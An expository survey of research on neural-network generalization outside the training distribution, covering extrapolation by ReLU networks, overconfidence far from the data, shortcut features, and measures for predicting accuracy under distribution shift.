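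In experiments by Chen and colleagues, Transformers that used only relative positions were trained to copy strings of one to five symbols and failed on strings of six to ten. A version that compares distances to special tokens, such as the equals sign, succeeded. Chen and colleagues also note that adding a few long examples to the training data can help a great deal, because an interpolator that ignores the later positions no longer fits the data. But these examples may have only a slight effect on the loss. Reizinger and colleagues prove that two language models can have almost the same test loss even though only one can learn a task from examples in its prompt.

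A network's initial weights can also determine how it handles inputs it never saw. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained Transformers with two attention layers to sort lists of 16 different integers. All the networks had the same design and training data, and they sorted random lists of this length perfectly. Removing the second attention layer had no effect on some networks and reduced the accuracy of others to about zero. Only the networks that used both layers could sort much longer lists. When the task was to find the smallest number in a list, the networks that used one layer generalized better.

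The runs differed only in their initial weights, so no score of the learned function alone can explain why one run ends with the first kind of network and another with the second. If we measure complexity by the number of layers a network uses, the more complex networks did better at sorting and the simpler ones did better at finding the minimum.

Some of the inputs that exposed the difference were rare rather than strictly unseen. The one-layer networks failed to sort runs of consecutive integers, even short ones. Random lists of 16 numbers hardly ever contain only consecutive integers, so these failures had no visible effect on test accuracy. Longer lists drawn from the same range are more crowded, so neighbouring values become common. Measuring on-data complexity with ordinary test lists would probably miss this weakness, but choosing crowded lists of the same length would reveal it.

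### New combinations of attributes

The simplest continuation is often wrong in these examples, but Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, describe a case where it seems to be right. They trained a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, on 200,000 small pictures of circles. Each picture had a three-bit label for its background (light or dark), circle color (blue or red) and circle size (large or small). Training used only the labels 000, 001, 010 and 100, but the model also produced accurate pictures for the other four.

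To study the alternatives, Ge and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with a two-layer network and trained it to return its three inputs unchanged, using 400 points clustered around the four training labels. A well-trained network also returned its inputs unchanged near the other four labels. Those labels are at most √2 units from the nearest training label, so the experiment doesn't test inputs far outside the training range.

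They then trained other networks on the same task with 400 extra examples near the held-out labels, all with deliberately wrong answers. Some of these networks learned to shift each held-out cluster to a random place, and others to move it to the position of a different label or to reverse its bits. All of them still fitted the original task near the training labels, but the sum of their squared weights and biases was consistently larger. Part of this difference could come from fitting eight clusters instead of four. Only one run trained on all eight clusters, in the comparison with reversed bits, had the right answers throughout.

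Measuring the slope at the clusters would not detect the wrong answers. A network that shifts a whole cluster still changes its output by the same amount as its input within that cluster, so it has the same Jacobian there as the correct network. Reversing the bits changes the sign of the Jacobian but not its norm. To fit the wrong answers, the network has to bend in the gaps between clusters. Complexity away from both the training data and the test inputs could therefore distinguish a good continuation from a bad one here, and the size of the weights may reflect that complexity.

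The success also depends on the task. The values at 000, 001, 010 and 100 determine a linear function of three inputs with a constant added, so the only such function that fits is the one that returns the inputs unchanged. If the task were instead to output 1 for labels with an odd number of 1s and 0 for the rest, the linear function that fits the same four labels would be the sum of the bits. It would give 2 instead of 0 for labels with two 1s, and 3 instead of 1 for 111.

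Ge and colleagues assume that the true model is the simplest of all those that fit the training distribution. They study a method that minimizes the training loss plus λR(β), where R(β) is the complexity of the model with parameters β. If every wrong model is more complex than the true one by at least a fixed amount, the method's excess loss on the new inputs falls roughly as 1/n with n training examples. Without a fixed gap, they require the distance between the true model's parameters and those of any other model that fits to be at most the difference in complexity raised to a power τ. The rate is then about n^(−(1 − 2/(3τ))), or n^(−2/3) when τ = 2. These results show how favoring simplicity can lead to the true model if it is the simplest, but whether it is depends on the task and on the choice of R.

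## How networks behave far outside the training range

When inputs are strings of bits, some networks extrapolate using the lowest-degree polynomial that fits the training data. Numerical inputs can lie any distance from the data, and far enough away, a ReLU network's output changes linearly along any fixed direction.

### Beyond the last boundary

If we define linear regions by which neurons are active, a ReLU network has finitely many regions, and each is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. As we move away from the origin in a fixed direction, we can't re-enter a region we have left, because the straight path between the two visits would have to lie inside it. We therefore cross only finitely many boundaries, and the network is affine beyond the last one. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) give this proof in *Why ReLU networks yield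 high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*.

Local complexity falls to zero in nearly every direction. After we have travelled a distance t in the direction v, the surface w·x = b on which a first-layer neuron switches is

|t(w·v) − b| / ‖w‖

away. This distance grows in proportion to t unless we happen to move parallel to the surface. The boundaries of deeper neurons also recede in nearly every direction, so a neighbourhood of fixed size eventually contains none.

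The error can grow without limit outside the training range. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, consider a network that learns x² from examples on [−3, 3]. The slope of x² at 3 is 6, so beyond 3 a network that fits well roughly follows the line 9 + 6(x − 3), and its error is about (x − 3)².

| x | True value | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 1 |
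| 10 | 100 | 51 | 49 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 591 | 9,409 |

The network has a slope of 6 and no region boundaries at x = 4 or x = 100, so its complexity is the same at both points. The slope depends on how the network fits the edge of its data, where training constrains bending least.

A ReLU network that learns |x| from an interval around 0 is just as simple outside that interval, but its error there is practically zero. The network continues in straight lines, which is correct here because |x| is also made of two straight lines and the training data include the corner where they meet.

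Rocha and colleagues also trained networks with other activation functions on x². One used 64 GELUs, a smooth activation similar to the ReLU and common in transformers. A single GELU grows on one side and flattens on the other, but fitting x² usually takes some neurons that grow to the left and others that grow to the right, so the network grew in both directions. Its slopes far from the data were 5.50 and −5.93, and at x = 200 it returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000. A network of sigmoids, which level off on both sides, flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Its error on an unlimited domain is unbounded because x² keeps growing, although Rocha and colleagues describe it as bounded. At x = 10, a prediction of 23 would be 77 too low, a larger error than the straight line's.

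### How soon the straight lines begin

The convexity argument doesn't establish how far out the last boundary lies. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) addresses this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, in the limit of infinite width and infinitely small training steps. Counting regions no longer helps in this limit, because the network has infinitely many neurons. The paper proves that the slope in any direction approaches a constant, and is within ε of it at a distance of order 1/ε. Reducing the difference to a tenth therefore takes about ten times the distance.

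Real networks became nearly linear much sooner. When Xu and colleagues fitted straight lines to the predictions just outside the training range, the lines always accounted for more than 99% of the variance. The networks therefore failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root targets. With suitable settings, they succeeded on the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, which is linear along every ray from the origin, though not linear overall.

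Even when the target function is linear, the network needs suitable training data to extrapolate correctly. Xu and colleagues prove that it converges to the correct linear function everywhere if the training distribution covers every direction from the origin. With two inputs, examples at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) are enough in their idealised setting. Errors were much larger when one input was constant in training, because the data then left out most directions.

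A network can extrapolate a nonlinear function if its design already includes the right nonlinearity. Networks with one hidden layer of squaring neurons extrapolated quadratic functions well, but deeper ones did not, because each added layer raises the degree of the polynomial. A graph neural network, which passes information between connected nodes, can find shortest paths in graphs larger than those in training if its design includes taking a minimum, because it then only has to learn the additions, which are linear.

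### Confidence that grows with distance

In a classifier, the straight lines are the raw scores of the classes. With two classes, the difference between the scores far from the data is at + b for some constants a and b, and the probability of one class is

1 / (1 + e^(−(at + b))).

If a = 0.1 and b = 0, this probability is 73% at a distance of 10 and 99.995% at 100. Hein and colleagues prove that a ReLU classifier's confidence in some class approaches 100% as the input moves farther away in almost every direction. The proof requires only that no two classes have identical slopes in the same region, a condition they expect ordinary training to satisfy.

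Because probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1, the slope of the probability at a distance of 100 is only about 0.0000045. The classifier therefore has no region boundaries nearby and almost no sensitivity to its input, yet it assigns one answer a probability near 1 without any evidence for it.

Hein and colleagues tested how far one must go in practice by multiplying images of random noise by a growing factor until normally trained classifiers were 99.9% confident. In the table, SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers. The noise in the third column is smoothed and has the brightness range of ordinary images.

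| Training data | Mean confidence on test images | Mean confidence on noise | Median factor for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 46.3% | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 98.0% | 72.0% | 28.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 82.5% | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 61.4% | 9.9 |

Most of the enlarged inputs are not valid images, because their values exceed the maximum brightness. But the classifiers were also highly confident on valid inputs. When Hein and colleagues clipped the values to the permitted range, each of the four classifiers was still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the clipped inputs.

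They also trained networks to give every class the same probability on noise and on the inputs near it where the network was most confident. For CIFAR-10, this lowered the confidence on noise from 82.5% to 10%, while the test error only changed from 8.87% to 8.44%. The factor by which an input had to be multiplied to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3, but multiplying by a large enough factor still produced high confidence, as the theorem predicts.

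### Drift towards a constant

All four classifiers in the table were less confident on noise than on their own test images. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, argue that this is part of a general pattern. As inputs become less like the training data, predictions tend to approach the constant c that minimises the average training loss,

(1/N) Σ L(c, yᵢ),

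where the yᵢ are the N training labels. For squared error, this constant is the mean label. For a classifier with ten equally common categories, it is a probability of 10% for each.

Kang and colleagues found this drift across eight datasets of images and text. The unfamiliar inputs included corrupted photographs, sketches of objects that appeared as photographs in the training data, and product reviews by new users. To measure how unfamiliar a set of inputs was, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The classifier scored 0.5 if it couldn't tell them apart and 1 if it always could. The higher the score, the closer the predictions were to the constant. Networks that also estimated their own uncertainty gave higher estimates on distorted inputs, so the drift was not just outputs shrinking towards zero.

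Each layer computes Wφ + b from the features φ it receives. After training, the weights W respond mainly to a few directions that are common among the features of training inputs. The features of an unfamiliar input lie less in those directions, so Wφ is smaller, and the signal shrinks further with each layer. If five layers in a row each passed on half the usual signal, about 3% would remain. The biases b don't depend on the input, so they come to dominate the output.

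To check the role of the biases, Kang and colleagues set the features in a late layer to zero, and the output was close to the optimal constant. They also prove that in a simplified network with one bias and labels of 1 or −1, training makes the bias proportional to the sum of the labels of the examples with the smallest margin. The bias approximates the optimal constant if these examples have the same mix of labels as the whole training set, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they do.

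Predictions don't always drift toward the constant. Adversarially altered digits produced larger features than ordinary digits in every layer, and predictions moved away from the constant. In a network that estimated people's ages from photographs, blurring the faces caused the usual drift, but adding impulse noise (scattered extreme pixels) enlarged the features and raised the estimated ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network treated uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. Even when predictions do drift, they can remain far from the constant. The CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence was 82.5% on noise, much closer to its 94.9% on test images than to the 10% of a uniform prediction.

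### What "far" means

Xu, Hein and their colleagues move away from the data by increasing the length (Euclidean norm) of the input vector without limit. Kang and colleagues change what an image shows but mostly keep its brightness in the normal range, which limits its length. For example, an image of 784 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1 has a length of at most 28. Kang and colleagues' theory also covers only inputs with a length of at most 1.

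Both effects can occur in the same network. Suppose a distortion reduces the output of a ReLU network without biases to a hundredth of its usual size. The output of such a network scales with its input, so multiplying the distorted input by 100 restores the usual size, and multiplying it by 10,000 makes the output a hundred times larger than usual. In a network with biases, the biases can dominate the output at ordinary input lengths and become negligible at very large ones. The output may then be close to the constant for a distorted image but grow along a straight line once the image's pixel values are multiplied by a large enough factor.

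Rocha and colleagues reconcile the results by pointing to high-dimensional inputs, bounded outputs and layers that normalize their signals. Bounded outputs alone can't explain the drift toward the optimal constant, because the probabilities in Hein and colleagues' theorem are also bounded but approach 100% instead. Normalization isn't necessary, since Kang and colleagues found similar shrinkage without it.

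Layer normalization affects how a network behaves on inputs with very large values. It subtracts the mean of a layer's signals and divides by their standard deviation, so multiplying all the signals by the same positive number doesn't change the result. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that a single layer normalization anywhere in an infinitely wide network keeps the network's expected output bounded over the whole input domain. Without layer normalization, some training sets make the expected output grow without limit.

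Ziomek and colleagues tested smaller networks on protein data, training on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and testing on larger ones. Layer normalization raised the share of variance explained, R², from 0.31 to 0.50 on the larger proteins, but only from 0.58 to about 0.60 on new proteins of the familiar sizes. They note that a bounded prediction can still be wrong, for example when the true trend is a straight line.

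How far an input is from the training data also depends on how the input is represented. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, trained a network on sin x between −π and π and tested it between π and 3π. The average error was 156% of the average size of the target, so always answering 0 would have been more accurate. When they gave the network sin x and cos x as inputs instead of x, the error fell to 0.3%. Each test input then matched one from the training range, so the network no longer had to extrapolate.

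The distance between computer programs can be measured by what they do or by how their code looks. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, trained small transformers to write a formula given 1,000 of its input–output pairs. They arranged millions of formulas by the shape of their graphs or the structure of their code, trained on the central 80% of each arrangement, and tested on the outer 20%.

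| Arrangement | Correct on first attempt, central region | Correct on first attempt, outer region |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the graph | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| Structure of the code | 18.8% | 13.0% |

New behaviour thus didn't lower the success rate when the code was of a familiar kind, but unfamiliar code lowered it by about 30%. Larger transformers did better on both kinds of code, but the gap between the two remained. These networks had at most eight layers and wrote no intermediate reasoning, so the results don't show what much larger language models can do.

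A network that outputs a formula doesn't have to extend the curve itself. If the curve is x² and the network outputs x × x, the answer is right at x = 10 and at x = 10,000, even though the network has the same kinds of components as one that would continue the curve in a straight line.

### Safe defaults and large errors

Far from the training data, a network's function can have low complexity because its output is nearly constant. Whether this leads to safe answers or large errors depends on the constant. Kang and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which a correct classification earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and abstaining earns 0. With ten equally common categories, always choosing the same one earns (1 − 9 × 4)/10 = −3.5 points on average. As photographs become more distorted, a network trained to predict these rewards drifts towards −3.5 for every category and 0 for abstaining,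 so it abstains more often. An ordinary classifier drifts towards a probability of 10% for each category but never abstains.

Training can also determine how language models answer unfamiliar questions. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on trivia questions. When the training answer to questions outside its knowledge was "I don't know", the model gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. When those training questions had their true answers instead, it gave more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar. Assigning the same number of "I don't know" answers to training questions at random didn't make the model more likely to give that answer to unfamiliar questions than to familiar ones.

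When a network predicts a quantity, reverting to a constant outside the training range can give a larger error than continuing in a straight line. For example, the optimal constant for x² on [−3, 3] is its mean, 3, which is 97 too low at x = 10. The tangent at x = 3 predicts 51, which is 49 too low.

Aguilar and colleagues trained models on noisy values of x² for x between 1 and 2, then tested them for x between 2 and 10. An ordinary network's average error was 85% of the target's average size. The error was about 80% for TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables of numbers, because its predictions stayed within the range of the training labels. For evenly spaced test inputs, always predicting 4, the value of x² at x = 2, would give an error of 90%, and following the tangent at x = 2 would give an error of 52%.

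Part of the difficulty is that other functions fit the training data nearly as well. The function 4^(x − 1) equals x² at x = 1 and x = 2 and stays close to it in between, but at x = 10 it is 262,144 instead of 100. Aguilar and colleagues prove that no method can reliably distinguish two such functions from training data if the noise is large enough compared with the difference between them. But in this experiment, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 and the functions differed by about 0.19 on average. By Aguilar and colleagues' formula, 25 examples would be enough to choose the correct function of the two about 99% of the time. So the network failed more because of how it continues functions outside the training range than because of noise. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of x and y reduced the error to 3.2%, because log x² = 2 log x is a straight line in log x both inside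 and outside the training range.

*Into the danger zone* (2026) studies more generally which assumptions about the target make stable extrapolation possible. It derives guarantees that depend on the support of the test distribution but not on how often each test input occurs.

Agreement between networks cannot replace such assumptions. Rocha and colleagues trained six networks on sin(x² + y²) at distances of 1 to 2.2 from the origin and tested them at distances of 2.2 to 4. The combined networks' error was above 4, although the function stays between −1 and 1. The networks' disagreement was only about a quarter of their error. Rocha and colleagues attribute this low disagreement to the networks continuing in similar straight lines.

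Anyone who recognised the formula's repeating pattern could have answered 56.3% of the test questions from the values in the training range. The inputs for those questions had a mean distance to the nearest training example of 1.16, compared with 0.82 for the rest. A rule that rejected inputs for being far from the training data would therefore have rejected many questions that could be answered from that data.

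## Predicting performance when the input distribution changes

We often know roughly what kind of new input a network will receive. A classifier trained on photographs may have to label sketches, or a model trained on book reviews may have to judge medicine reviews. The training distribution is usually called the source, and the new distribution the target. To predict accuracy on the target, we could measure the network's complexity at source inputs, at unlabeled target inputs, or over the whole input domain.

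Measuring complexity at source inputs or over the whole domain gives each network a single score, whatever the target is. Such a score can rank networks, but it can't show that one network will do well on sketches and badly on cartoons. A score computed at target inputs can differ between targets.

### Invariance around the new inputs

Ng, Hulkund and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Neighborhood Invariance*, measure complexity at the target inputs. They make ten altered copies of each input, for example by shifting an image or replacing words in a text, and let the network classify the copies and the original. The score is

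μ(f, x) = maxⱼ pⱼ(x),

where pⱼ(x) is the share of these eleven inputs that the network puts in class j. If nine of the eleven get the same answer, the score is 0.82. A high average over the target inputs means that the network's answer seldom changes near them. The calculation needs no labels and no access to the network's weights.

They tested 4,644 networks on more than 100 pairs of source and target, with images, product reviews and sentence pairs. They compared the score with accuracy using Kendall's τ, the share of network pairs that the score ranks correctly minus the share it ranks incorrectly. A τ of 0.77 means that about 88% of network pairs are ranked correctly. The table also shows the better of two versions of a rival method, average thresholded confidence (ATC). ATC uses labelled source data to choose a confidence threshold, then predicts that accuracy on the target equals the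 share of target inputs with confidence above it.

| Target | τ for invariance | τ for ATC |
|---|---|---|
| Collections similar to ImageNet | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet-A, photographs chosen to be hard for classifiers | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Collections similar to CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Digits and house numbers | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Reviews of other kinds of product (RoBERTa) | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Sentence pairs from other genres (RoBERTa) | 0.75 | 0.58 |

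RoBERTa is a language model pretrained on a large amount of text. On ImageNet-A, invariance ranked the networks fairly well, but the accuracies predicted from it were wrong by about 31 percentage points on average.

Ng and colleagues also tried two measures based on the size of the weights, and found correlations close to zero or negative. One measure uses the most that each layer can stretch its input, as the layer-by-layer bound on the Lipschitz constant does, so it is the closest in the study to a whole-domain measure. Its poor result is weak evidence against whole-domain complexity, because that bound can be far from the function's true steepness.

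Each of these correlations is between invariance and accuracy on the same inputs. They show that invariance on target inputs is useful for predicting target accuracy, but not that it is a better predictor than invariance on source inputs.

The result depends on how one alters the inputs. For digits and house numbers, shifting the image gave a τ of 0.67, but flipping and cropping it gave −0.32. A flipped digit may no longer be a digit, so the network's output for it is weak evidence of how the network handles real digits. The first version of the paper, *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness* (2022), describes the score as sensitivity along the data manifold and suggests that the unsuccessful alterations reflect the manifold poorly.

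How well invariance predicts accuracy also depends on distance from the training data. In an artificial task, Ng and colleagues trained 200 small networks to tell whether points lay inside or outside a sphere in 16 dimensions. All the training points lay near one pole. Invariance predicted accuracy well close to that pole, but the correlation was near zero 45 degrees away and negative beyond that. A network whose output has become constant gets a perfect invariance score of 1, however inaccurate it is.

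Some of the same decline appeared on real text. When networks trained on general sentence pairs were tested on pairs from clinical notes, the best τ was 0.54 for RoBERTa and 0.25 for convolutional networks trained from random weights.

### The same quantity at source and target

Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, come closer to comparing the regions directly. They trained about 12,000 image classifiers on three collections, each divided into several domains. RotatedMNIST contains digits rotated by different angles, PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and VLCS combines four sets of photographs. They trained each network on some of the domains and tested it on another, the target domain. They used half of the target images to compute the measures and the other half to calculate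 the error.

The table gives rank correlations with target error. For the last column, Vedantam and colleagues combined each measure with the error on held-out source images, using the same formula for every dataset.

| Measure | Inputs used | Alone | With source error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source error | Labelled source | 0.71 | – |
| Entropy of predictions | Source | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Entropy of predictions | Target | 0.73 | 0.78 |
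| Jacobian norm | Source or target | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Path norm | None | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| Divergence | Source and target | 0.15 | 0.36 |

The entropy of a network's predictions is high when the network is uncertain. Entropy isn't a measure of complexity, but it is the only quantity here with separate results for source and target inputs. It predicted target error better when measured at target inputs than at source inputs, where it didn't improve on the prediction from source error alone.

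Vedantam and colleagues illustrate the difference with networks trained on digits rotated by 30 to 75 degrees. These networks did better on digits rotated by 15 degrees than on upright ones. The source error is the same in both cases, but the predictions were visibly more confident at 15 degrees. The advantage of target entropy comes from RotatedMNIST, though. On PACS and VLCS, the source error alone was the better predictor, by about 0.07 in each case.

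The Jacobian norm predicts accuracy fairly well on new data from the same source, but it was unreliable when the input distribution changed. Its correlation with target error was 0.83 on RotatedMNIST and about 0 on PACS and VLCS. Vedantam and colleagues computed the norm at both source and target inputs but included only the best-performing variant in their main comparison, so the 0.42 reported there doesn't show which inputs give better predictions.

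The divergence comes from a classical theory, which bounds the target error by

source error + divergence + λ.

Here the divergence measures how easily a classifier can tell source inputs from target inputs using the network's internal features, and λ is the lowest combined error that a single classifier could achieve on both. The bound can hold but be of little use for prediction, because a network may clearly separate sketches from photographs in its internal features and still classify dogs correctly in both.

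### Later tests of invariance

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) cites neighborhood invariance as robust on unfamiliar data where other methods fail. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) report more mixed results for it in *ODP-Bench*. They tested ten ways of predicting accuracy without target labels, using 1,444 networks and 29 targets. Invariance was among the better methods. Its rank correlation with accuracy exceeded 0.7 on 15 of the 27 image targets but was negative on four.

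| Target | What changes | Invariance | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICO++ | Background | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruption | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| ImageNet-A | Difficulty | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| DomainNet | Artistic style | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| RxRx1, images of cells | Laboratory batch | −0.54 | 0.98 |
| Camelyon17, tissue slides | Data collection | −0.51 | 0.30 |
| Waterbirds | Background no longer matches the bird | −0.19 | 0.22 |
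| CheXpert, chest X-rays | Patient group | −0.79 | 0.05 |

On RxRx1, ATC ranked the networks almost perfectly using the same target images on which invariance failed, so the failure must come from the invariance measure and not from the choice of region. The Waterbirds figure comes from only 30 networks, and the true value could easily be zero, but the CheXpert figure is too large to dismiss this way.

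On average, the ten methods did worst on Waterbirds, CheXpert and CelebA, a collection of portraits. In all three, the target is the group of images on which networks usually do worst. In CelebA, for example, most blond people in the training images are women, and networks confidently classify blond men as not blond. Yu and colleagues suspected that such misleading associations caused the methods to fail. To test this, they split PACS by category, which creates groups without a strong misleading association, and invariance reached correlations of 0.76 to 0.85 on each group. This is only indirect support for their explanation, because the methods had failed on other datasets.

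### Why a simple rule can transfer badly

A shortcut feature predicts the label in training but not on the target distribution. A small example shows why complexity measures have trouble with such features. Suppose four entries, each +1 or −1, describe a photograph of a bird. Three of them, a₁, a₂ and a₃, describe the bird, and their majority is always the correct label. The fourth, b, describes the background and equals the label in every training example. All eight combinations of a₁, a₂ and a₃ are equally common.

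One network learns the rule b, and another learns the majority of a₁, a₂ and a₃. Both classify every example from the source distribution correctly. In the target distribution, every bird appears in front of the wrong background.

| Inputs | Sensitivity of b | Sensitivity of majority | Accuracy of b | Accuracy of majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 1 | 1.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Target | 1 | 1.5 | 0% | 100% |
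| All 16 possible inputs | 1 | 1.5 | 50% | 100% |

A network with a simplicity bias would prefer the background rule because it is simpler on the source. The rule is also simpler on the target and over the whole domain, because it depends on a single entry everywhere. Moving the sampling region therefore doesn't reveal that the rule uses the wrong entry.

The same reasoning applies to invariance. Rotating a photograph of a water bird on land usually leaves the land in the picture, so a network that relies on the background gives the same wrong answer for every copy. Measuring invariance can reveal that a network's answers have become unstable, as probably happens on many corrupted images, but not that it is making a stable mistake. Among networks that rely on a shortcut to different degrees, the most stable may be the least accurate.

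### How much data it takes to give up a shortcut

Whether a network adopts the shortcut depends partly on how much it gains by learning something harder. Marty and colleagues describe this trade-off as compression. In their theory, training on N examples selects the rule p with the smallest value of

L(p) + N·ℓ(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and ℓ(p) is the average number of further bits needed to record each label once the rule has made its prediction.

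Suppose the colour of a digit predicts its label correctly 75% of the time and its shape always does. Encoding each label then takes another 0.81 bits under the colour rule and none under the shape rule. If the colour rule takes 100 bits to describe and the shape rule takes 2,000, the total for N examples is 100 + 0.81N bits with colour and 2,000 bits with shape. The colour rule gives the shorter description up to about 2,340 examples, and the shape rule does beyond that.

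Marty and colleagues tested the theory on small coloured images of handwritten digits, which a network had to sort into those below 5 and the rest. They estimated L(p) from how quickly a network learned the rule, adding up its excess loss on new examples,

L(p) ≈ Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − ℓ_N),

where ℓᵢ is the loss on the next example when the network has trained on those before it, and ℓ_N is the loss at the end. A simple rule, by this measure, is one that a network learns from few examples. To isolate each rule, they shuffled every feature except the one it uses. They computed ℓ(p) on held-out images from the unaltered training distribution. Apart from the shuffling, this is an on-data measure, and it uses no examples from the target.

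In one set of experiments, colour was the shortcut, and networks relied on it when data were scarce but on shape when there were more. In another set, shape was the simpler rule but agreed with only 85% of the labels. Each image also had one of 100 patterns in its last column of pixels, which indicated whether red stood for high or low digits in that image. A network that memorised the patterns could combine them with the colour to predict every label. With enough data, networks switched from shape to this more complex rule, which fails if the link between pattern and colour changes. More data from the same source can therefore improve transfer when the reliable rule is the more complex one and worsen it when the reliable rule is the simpler one.

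The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across different strengths of correlation and numbers of patterns. That is impressive for such a simple theory, but the networks had only two hidden layers, and they switched gradually from one feature to the other rather than all at once. The theory also needs a list of the features a network might use. It can predict which one the network will use, but someone must already know which of them will stop working on the target.

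### When more complexity helps

Shortcuts are only one reason the best amount of complexity depends on the target. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* examines three versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Two use residual networks (RN50 and RN101), and one uses a vision transformer.

The study divides each image into coarse, medium and fine detail by frequency. It takes two images from different classes, gradually replaces one band of the first image with the same band of the second, and adds up the changes in a class score along the way. After dividing by the distance between the two bands, it obtains a sensitivity for each band. The ratio

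sensitivity to coarse detail / sensitivity to fine detail

serves as the measure of simplicity bias. A higher ratio counts as simpler, because reacting to fine detail requires a function that changes rapidly. For networks fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, the paths run between CIFAR-10 images, so the measure describes the function on and between source images.

The researchers varied simplicity by smoothing the corner of the ReLU before fine-tuning. The table shows results for RN50. The first row uses the ordinary ReLU, and the last uses the smoothest version with results on all three targets. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer collection of similar photographs, and the adversarial examples come from a standard method that follows the network's gradient.

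| Ratio | CIFAR-10.1 | Corrupted images | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.59 | 90.2% | 79.7% | 41.2% |
| 2.01 | 90.9% | 79.5% | 40.7% |
| 2.24 | 91.4% | 81.3% | 28.1% |
| 2.39 | 92.3% | 78.6% | 26.6% |

As the ratio rose, accuracy on the new photographs in CIFAR-10.1 improved slightly, by about 42 of roughly 2,000 images, and accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images also rose slightly. Accuracy on adversarial examples fell by much more, while accuracy on corrupted images peaked at an intermediate ratio. The vision transformer showed the same pattern when the researchers adjusted its layer normalization instead. On photographs from wildlife cameras, the residual networks did best on average with less smoothing than on CIFAR-10. The researchers suggest that recognising animals in these larger, more intricate pictures depends more on fine detail.

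A sensitivity score that didn't separate the bands stayed at 0.31 or 0.32 for RN50 throughout, so it couldn't have predicted any of these changes. The ratio could have, but only if it was already known whether a higher value would help or hurt on that target. Vedantam and colleagues had a similar problem. The correlation for the Jacobian norm combined with source error rose from 0.76 to 0.83 when they fitted a separate formula for each set of domains, but fitting such a formula requires networks whose error on the target is already known.

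### Obtaining target inputs

Measuring at the target requires a sample from it, and a hospital about to install a new scanner may not have any images from it yet. A very small sample doesn't help much either. When Ng and colleagues reduced a set of 2,000 toy reviews in steps to 10, the correlation between invariance and accuracy fell. Using 100 altered copies of each review instead of 2 made little difference, so making more copies can't replace collecting more inputs.

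Unlabelled inputs are enough to rank networks by invariance, but not to estimate their accuracy. Ng and colleagues fit a straight line to the invariance scores and accuracies of other networks on the same target, then use it to convert a network's score into a predicted accuracy. Fitting the line requires labels, and they advise checking any estimate against a labelled test set.

When no target inputs are available, the error on held-out source data is a reasonable starting point. In experiments by Vedantam and colleagues, it had a correlation of 0.71 with target error, but networks with the same source accuracy could still differ considerably on the target. Researchers who suspect a particular shortcut can build a substitute for the target, as Marty and colleagues did with test images in which only the shape, only the colour or only the pattern agreed with the label.

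A few labels can also provide information that a large unlabelled sample can't. In the bird example, the two networks disagree about every target photograph. A million unlabelled photographs would reveal only that disagreement, whereas one labelled photograph would show which network is right.
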